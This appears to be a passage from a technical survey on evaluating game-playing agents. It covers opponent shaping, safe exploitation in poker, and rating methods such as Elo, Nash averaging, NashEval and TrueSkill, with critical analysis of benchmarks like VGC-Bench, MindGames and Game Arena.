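In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's own changes caused its opponent to cooperate. Their agent, DUOS, learns with an update rule that was itself learned. It played a naive learner for 50 matches of 20 rounds, and both players updated their policies between matches.

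At the start, both players cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The naive learner's cooperation evidently depends on the sequence of policies DUOS used before its final one.

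With the standard payoffs, the final cooperation rates imply about 4.4 points a round for DUOS and 0.6 for the naive learner. The learner would have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so it had not reached a best response when the test ended. It might recover in a longer match, and a faster learner might do so within the 50 matches.

When DUOS played a copy of itself, however, both players cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds, and pairs from different training runs did similarly well. Testing DUOS against only one of these opponents would have shown either exploitation or cooperation, but not both.

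### Exploiting weak poker players safely

In two-player poker, equilibrium play is safe but wins less from weak opponents than a best response would. However, *StratFormer* (2026) notes that a best response can be highly exploitable if the player has misjudged the opponent.

A restricted response prepares the player for an opponent that follows a predicted strategy with probability *p* and is otherwise free to do anything. Setting *p* to 0 gives equilibrium play, and setting it to 1 gives the best response to the prediction. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, calculated the trade-off between gain and exploitability in Leduc poker. Against an opponent that calls far too often, a *p* of 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability.

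Their program updates its prediction as it plays and raises *p* as the evidence grows. Before using a new strategy, it calculates that strategy's exploitability exactly and rejects anything above a set limit, here 0.15 chips a hand. Over the last fifth of 800-hand matches, it won an average of 0.209 chips a hand from 24 weak opponents. A player who knew their strategies exactly would have won 1.169. The program won much less because it limited its own exploitability and had to learn about its opponents.

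The budget mattered most against opponents that adapted. One deliberately played badly until the program started exploiting it, then switched to a best response. It won 0.009 chips a hand from the program with the budget and 1.25 without it. Another opponent switched to a new best response every time the program changed its strategy. Against that opponent, the program lost 1.79 chips a hand without the budget, about 128 times as much as with it.

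Match length limited what the program could gain. Some opponents made small mistakes throughout the game instead of a few obvious ones, and detecting one such mistake could take about 1,000 observations. The program began exploiting 1 of 12 such opponents in matches of 800 hands, 5 in matches of 2,400 and 7 in matches of 5,000.

The method requires an exact best response for every strategy the program considers, so Li and Huang tested it only on small games. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) raises two further problems for adaptive players: small risks can add up over many hands, and a player may keep trusting an old record after the opponent has changed.

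### AlphaExploitem

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program that reads the full record of earlier hands against its current opponent. The program trained against earlier versions of itself and a set of hand-written weak players. In Leduc poker, these included a "maniac" that tries to raise 95% of the time, a "folder" that nearly always folds and a "calling station" that always calls.

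The researchers tested the program against these players and others it had not seen in training, using Leduc and the three-card game Kuhn poker. They then hid the record of earlier hands from the same trained program. The table gives average winnings per hand in big blinds (a standard forced bet), with an equilibrium player's winnings for comparison. AlphaExploitem's results are averages over eight training runs.

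| Game and opponents | With earlier hands | Without earlier hands | Equilibrium player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, familiar | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Kuhn, familiar | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Access to the earlier hands roughly doubled AlphaExploitem's winnings in Leduc and increased them by an even larger factor in Kuhn. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that the program exploits new opponents as well as familiar ones. In Leduc, however, the new opponents were easier to exploit. A best response would win an average of 1.92 big blinds a hand from them and 1.53 from the familiar ones. AlphaExploitem won about 60% of the possible amount from new opponents and 72% from familiar ones.

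AlphaExploitem still loses slightly to an equilibrium player. Murgoci and colleagues treat this small loss as evidence that learning to exploit did not weaken its basic play. But an equilibrium player doesn't look for weaknesses, and a best response can win far more than an equilibrium player does, as it would have against Timbers and colleagues' Leduc agent. Murgoci and colleagues did not measure AlphaExploitem's own exploitability.

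None of the weak test players responds to what AlphaExploitem does. One new Kuhn opponent switches between maniac and folder every 50 hands, but on a fixed schedule. The results therefore show how well the program adapts to opponents that don't adapt to it. Li and Huang's decoy would be a good next test because it would show how much the program loses after an opponent lures it away from safe play.

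### What to report

An evaluator should plot both players' scores over time and state the match length, how often each player updates and how large its learning steps are. The evaluator should also report if one player can see the other's policy or update after it. In the DUOS experiment, each player began at roughly 2.25 points a round, and a single average over all 50 matches would hide how far their scores diverged.

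The agent should also face fixed and adapting versions of the same opponent. If it earns more against the adapting version, it benefits from the opponent's learning. Freezing the agent instead, as Lee and colleagues did, tests whether the agent's own changes are responsible for the gain. For each fixed version, the evaluator should report when the weights were frozen and whether it can still remember earlier rounds, since Weis and colleagues' agents kept adapting after their weights were frozen.

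Outside zero-sum games, the report should state whether the players' combined score rose or fell and how each player's own score changed. When LOLA replaced one of two naive learners, both players gained. In the DUOS experiment, the combined score rose from about 4.5 points a round to 5, but the naive learner lost almost three quarters of its score.

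## Ratings from tournaments

An evaluator can easily publish every result from a tournament of five agents, which has only ten pairings. With fifty agents there are 1,225 pairings, so organisers usually reduce the results to one rating per agent. A rating doesn't show how an agent did against particular opponents, and it can change when other agents join or leave.

### One number per player

The best-known rating system is Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. According to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, uses it too. If players *i* and *j* have ratings *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the predicted probability that *i* wins is

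$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(r_i-r_j)/400}}$$

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two players' ratings. A lead of 100 points predicts a 64% win rate, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. After each game, a player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *p̂*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *p̂* is the player's predicted win rate, and *K* is usually 16 or 32. With a *K* of 32, beating an equally rated player adds 16 points, while beating someone rated 400 points lower adds about 3.

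Elo assumes that one number per player is enough to predict every match, so the odds have to multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A has to beat C at 6 to 1.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 90% of games. All three players win half their games and get equal ratings, so Elo predicts 50% for every match and is wrong by 40 percentage points each time. Then an exact copy of B enters the tournament, and everyone plays everyone else equally often.

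| Agent | Mean win rate before | Elo before | Mean win rate after | Elo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 63% | +72 |
| B (and its copy) | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 50% | 0 | 37% | −72 |

No agent has changed, but A now has two opponents it beats easily and C has two it loses to. The new ratings predict that A will win 70% of its games against C, but C wins 90% of them.

Near-copies are common because researchers often enter several versions of an agent from one training run. The pool of opponents affected the StarCraft ratings described earlier in the same way. Adding a script to the pool raised the ratings of teams that had trained against it.

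Cycles like the one between KataGo, its attacker and human amateurs also occur in ordinary tournaments. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined published results for seven versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues predicted all three favourites correctly by giving each player two extra numbers that capture cycles. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that people can still manipulate this extended rating by adding copies of players.

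### Nash averaging

To remove the effect of copies, Balduzzi and colleagues treat the table of results as a game in its own right. Two imaginary players each pick an agent from the tournament, and each player's payoff is the logarithm of the odds that its pick wins. At equilibrium, both use a mixture of agents that no other mixture beats on average. If there are several such mixtures, the method takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's rating is its average result against that mixture:

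$$\text{rating}_i=\sum_j p^*_j\,\log\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}$$

where *p*\*ⱼ is the weight of agent *j*. In the example, A, B and C each get a weight of one third, and all the ratings are 0. When the copy of B arrives, it and the original get one sixth each, and all the ratings stay at 0.

A drawback of Nash averaging is that it can give no weight to most of the agents. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every agent's rating depends only on its results against that one. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a study of simulated football, only three of ten teams got any weight, so results against the other seven had no effect on the ratings.

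The ratings can also jump when a result barely changes. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each in 82% of games, and A and C are almost even. If C wins 50.1% of its games against A, the three agents form a cycle. A and C then get almost half the weight each, and all three agents have a rating of 0. If A wins 50.1% instead, A gets all the weight, and B's rating drops to −1.5, the equivalent of winning 18% of games, even though B's own results are practically the same. A few hundred games per pairing are too few to distinguish 49.9% from 50.1%, so B's rating would depend on chance.

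Nash averaging also works only for two-player zero-sum games. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, introduced the first rating that is unaffected by copies of a policy in games with any number of players and any payoffs. They consider joint distributions over all players' policies from which no player gains by switching to a fixed policy, and choose the one where switching lowers payoffs the most. A policy's rating is the average change in payoff from switching to it, so the highest possible rating is 0.

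### NashEval

Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, reduce the sensitivity to noise. Their method, NashEval, uses a similar game but penalises mixtures that put too much weight on a few agents. One player picks a mixture π to maximise, and the other a mixture *q* to minimise,

$$\pi^{\top}Aq-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\pi\rVert^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert q\rVert^2$$

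where each entry of *A* is one agent's win rate against another minus its loss rate. (Other penalties are possible, for instance to account for the cost of running each agent.) The penalty guarantees a single equilibrium, and it limits how far the weights can move when the results change slightly. The larger λ is, the less they can move.

NashEval calculates a separate mixture for each context, such as a type of prompt or a driving situation, and reports the agents with positive weight as that context's winners. It also corrects for missing comparisons, because judges rarely see every pair of agents in every context.

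Ma and colleagues tested NashEval on five reinforcement learning agents that drive on a simulated highway, using the preferences of three judges in 256 settings. The exploitability of the recommended mixture was 0.066 for NashEval, 0.099 for the best version of the model behind Elo, and 0.105 for an equilibrium method that gave one answer for all contexts. Removing NashEval's correction for missing comparisons made little difference in this test, raising its exploitability to 0.068.

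However, the penalty brings back some of the effect of copies. In the three-agent cycle with a λ of 0.8, each agent starts with a third of the weight. After a copy of B joins, A has 36%, the two Bs have 36% between them, and C has 27%. A smaller λ would reduce this shift but make the weights more sensitive to noise.

### Rating the members of a team

Elo rates two players at a time. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games, also handles teams and matches with more than two sides. It stores an estimate of each player's skill along with the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after every match. In a given match, player *i* performs at a level *p*ᵢ that varies randomly around the player's skill *s*ᵢ. *SelfGoal* (2024), which uses TrueSkill to compare language models, gives the team's performance as

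$$t=\sum_{i\in\text{team}}p_i,\qquad p_i\sim\mathcal N(s_i,\beta^2)$$

The model predicts that the team with the higher total skill will win. *Evaluating Team Skill Aggregation in Online Competitive Games* (2021) notes that most later team rating systems also add up the skills of a team's members.

TrueSkill models a team's skill as the sum of its players' skills, so it can't represent two players who are only good together. Suppose P and Q share one convention for coordinating, and R and S share another. Against a fixed reference team, the pairs P–Q and R–S win 80% of games, and every mixed pair wins 20%. If all six pairs play equally often, each agent wins 40% of its games, so TrueSkill gives all four the same rating. It then predicts 40% for every pair, 40 percentage points too low for the matched pairs and 20 too high for the mixed ones. No other individual ratings would fix this, because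 the skills of P–Q and R–S add up to the same total as those of P–R and Q–S.

An evaluator can instead rate each pair as a unit, or add a term to the model for each pair. Both methods need many more games, since ten agents make 45 pairs.

### Roles of unequal strength

When one role is stronger, as the peasants' is in Dou Dizhu on random deals, the model should include the advantage explicitly:

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(r_i-r_j+h)/400}}$$

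Here *h* is the advantage of *i*'s role over *j*'s. If the stronger role wins 60% of games between equal players, *h* is 70 points. Without *h*, a player who gets the stronger role in two thirds of games would win 53% against equal opponents and be rated 23 points above them. Giving every player each role equally often removes this bias from the final ratings, but without *h*, a player who wins in the stronger role still gains too many points from that game.

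Using one value of *h* for all players assumes that the role helps them equally. If some agents are much better in one role than in another, each agent needs a separate rating for each role.

### VGC-Bench

In the Pokémon Video Game Championships, each player brings six Pokémon and uses four of them in a battle. *VGC-Bench* compares 11 agents, including scripts, a language model and networks trained by reinforcement learning. Every pair played 100 games.

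When all the trained agents had learned just one line-up, three of them formed a cycle. FP had trained against its own earlier versions, BCFP had trained the same way but started from a network that imitates people, and DO had trained against an equilibrium mixture of its earlier versions. FP beat BCFP by 83 games to 17, BCFP beat DO by 83 to 17, and DO beat FP by 62 to 38. Even the closest of these results is more than two standard errors from an even score.

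BCFP nevertheless has the highest Elo rating of the 11, at 1,768 to FP's 1,717. On the usual scale, a lead of that size means BCFP should win 57% of its games against FP, but it won 17%.

BCFP's overall lead over FP depends on which opponents are in the pool. BCFP won 75.7% of its games and FP won 72.8%. But BCFP won 94 games against a script that always chooses the most powerful move, while FP won 52. Without that script, FP would lead by 75.1% to 73.7%.

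The benchmark's Elo calculation also gives extra weight to lopsided results because it fits the ratings to the logarithm of the odds. Winning 99 out of 100 games instead of 98 against a random player counts as much as winning 67 instead of 50 against an equal player.

The benchmark then runs three tests on the highest-rated agents from groups trained with 1, 3, 10 and 30 line-ups. The win rates below are each agent's average against the other three.

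| Line-ups in training | Win rate with familiar line-ups | Win rate with unseen line-ups | Trained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 41% | about 100% |
| 3 | 57% | 36% | about 100% |
| 10 | 36% | 64% | about 100% |
| 30 | 22% | 60% | about 100% |

The agent that trained with only one line-up is clearly the best when the line-ups are familiar. It beat the agent trained with 30 in 92% of games, but lost 67% of games to it when both had to use line-ups they had never seen. The attackers, which started from the network that imitates people and trained for 3 million steps, beat all four agents almost every time, so the attacks can't be used to rank the agents. The same was true of the Street Fighter policies.

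Training with more line-ups may not be the only reason results improved on unseen line-ups. The highest-rated agents in the four groups came from three different training methods, so the method changed along with the number of line-ups.

The agent trained on one line-up won some matches against a player who had qualified for the World Championships, but strong human players learned to beat it after enough games. The humans played against BCFP, the agent with the highest Elo rating, rather than FP, which had beaten BCFP 83–17.

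### MindGames

*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a contest at NeurIPS 2025 in which 76 teams entered 944 language-model agents. In one of its four games, Secret Mafia, six players secretly receive roles: two mafia, a doctor, a detective and two villagers. The mafia know each other and choose someone to eliminate each night. By day, the surviving players talk and vote on whom to eliminate. The mafia won more often than the other roles, so an agent's rating partly depended on how often it was assigned to the mafia.

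In the contest's first stage, the organisers kept a few weak baseline agents online at all times, and some entrants raised their ratings by beating them repeatedly. This "rating farming" works under both Elo and TrueSkill when an agent does better against one opponent than its other results predict. Suppose an agent is rated 400 Elo points above a baseline based on its other results, so it is expected to win 91% of their games. If it uses a trick to win 99% instead, playing only the baseline would eventually lift it to about 800 points above.

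For the final stage, the organisers reset the ratings, matched the entrants mainly with each other, fixed the baselines' ratings and required more games. They later released a frozen reference pool, MG-Ref, so developers can test new agents in the same way. It contains four of the contest's highest-rated agents for Secret Mafia and three for the other games.

A new agent plays 96 games of Secret Mafia against the reference agents, 16 in each of the six seats. Since the game needs six players, one of the four reference agents fills two seats, and they take turns doing so. The game assigns roles at random in the usual proportions, so the new agent should be mafia in about 32 games, a villager in about 32, and the doctor and detective in about 16 each. Fixed random seeds give every new agent the same sequence of roles, so a sequence with slightly too many mafia games does not favour one newcomer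 over another.

During the test, only the new agent's rating changes, and the other ratings are frozen. The fixed schedule prevents rating farming because the new agent can't choose whom it plays. *MINDGAMES* presents the frozen ratings as the fix, but they would not be enough on their own. An agent that could play one frozen opponent as often as it liked would still climb to the rating that fits its results against that opponent. Freezing the ratings helps in another way, because agents tested months apart face opponents with the same policies and ratings.

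Developers can still tune an agent to beat these four opponents. The results for each role are also imprecise, because 16 games as the detective leave a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way.

The contest's final ratings are hard to compare across divisions. In Secret Mafia, the top agent in the division for small open models won 73% of its games and had a rating of 27.2, while the top agent in the unrestricted division won 83% and had a rating of 13.9. The divisions had different pools of agents and matched opponents differently, so neither the win rates nor the ratings show which agent is better.

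Other players' mistakes also affected the ratings. The top small-model agent made invalid moves in 4 of its 130 games, while other players did so in 129. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the Secret Mafia ranking mainly measures how well an agent survives its opponents' errors. The organisers chose reference agents that rarely make fatal errors, and the test reports errors separately from the rating.

### Game Arena

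*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan et al., 2026) schedules a full round-robin so that no language model can raise its rating by playing extra games against an easy opponent. Each pair of models plays 40 games of chess, with each model playing White in 20. Each pair also plays 20,000 hands of two-player poker, replaying every deal with the cards swapped.

Weak opponents can still influence the results. Grok 4 finished third in poker by average winnings, although it won a majority of matches against only three of its nine opponents. Its average depended on large wins over weak players such as GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of matches.

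The third game, Werewolf, is similar to Secret Mafia but has eight players: two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first changed the rules to better balance the two sides. When one model played all eight seats, the villagers' side won 73% of games under the standard rules and 57% under the new ones.

They then calculated each model's win rate in each role and set up a game between three imaginary players. Two of them each pick a model, and the third picks a role. The first two compete over the difference between their models' win rates in that role. The third player's payoff is the size of that difference, so it favours roles in which the win rates are far apart. The ratings come from an equilibrium that spreads weight over many models and roles, because an ordinary Nash equilibrium might depend on a single role with noisy results. The payoffs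 use the probability that one model's true win rate is higher than the other's, to further limit the effect of noise.

In this case, Elo and two voting methods ranked the eight models in the same order, and the full set of 31,472 games contained no cycles. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles each on average, so a cycle in a small tournament may be just noise.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also tried to rate pairs of teammates, but the results were too close to rank the 28 possible pairs. They suggest that missing data may partly explain this, because 368 of the 756 entries in the table of comparisons were empty. However, 336 of those entries are for pairs that share a model, which their method never compares. Only 32 of the 420 possible comparisons were missing, so the more likely explanation is that the pairs differed very little.

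Their other measure of teamwork is the average change in a team's win rate when one model replaces another. Gemini 3 Pro improved teams in every role, whichever model it replaced. The published formula subtracts the win rate after the swap from the one before, so a positive value should mean the swap hurt the team, but the text describes positive values as improvements. The measure averages over all possible teammates, so it could still miss two models that play well only with each other.
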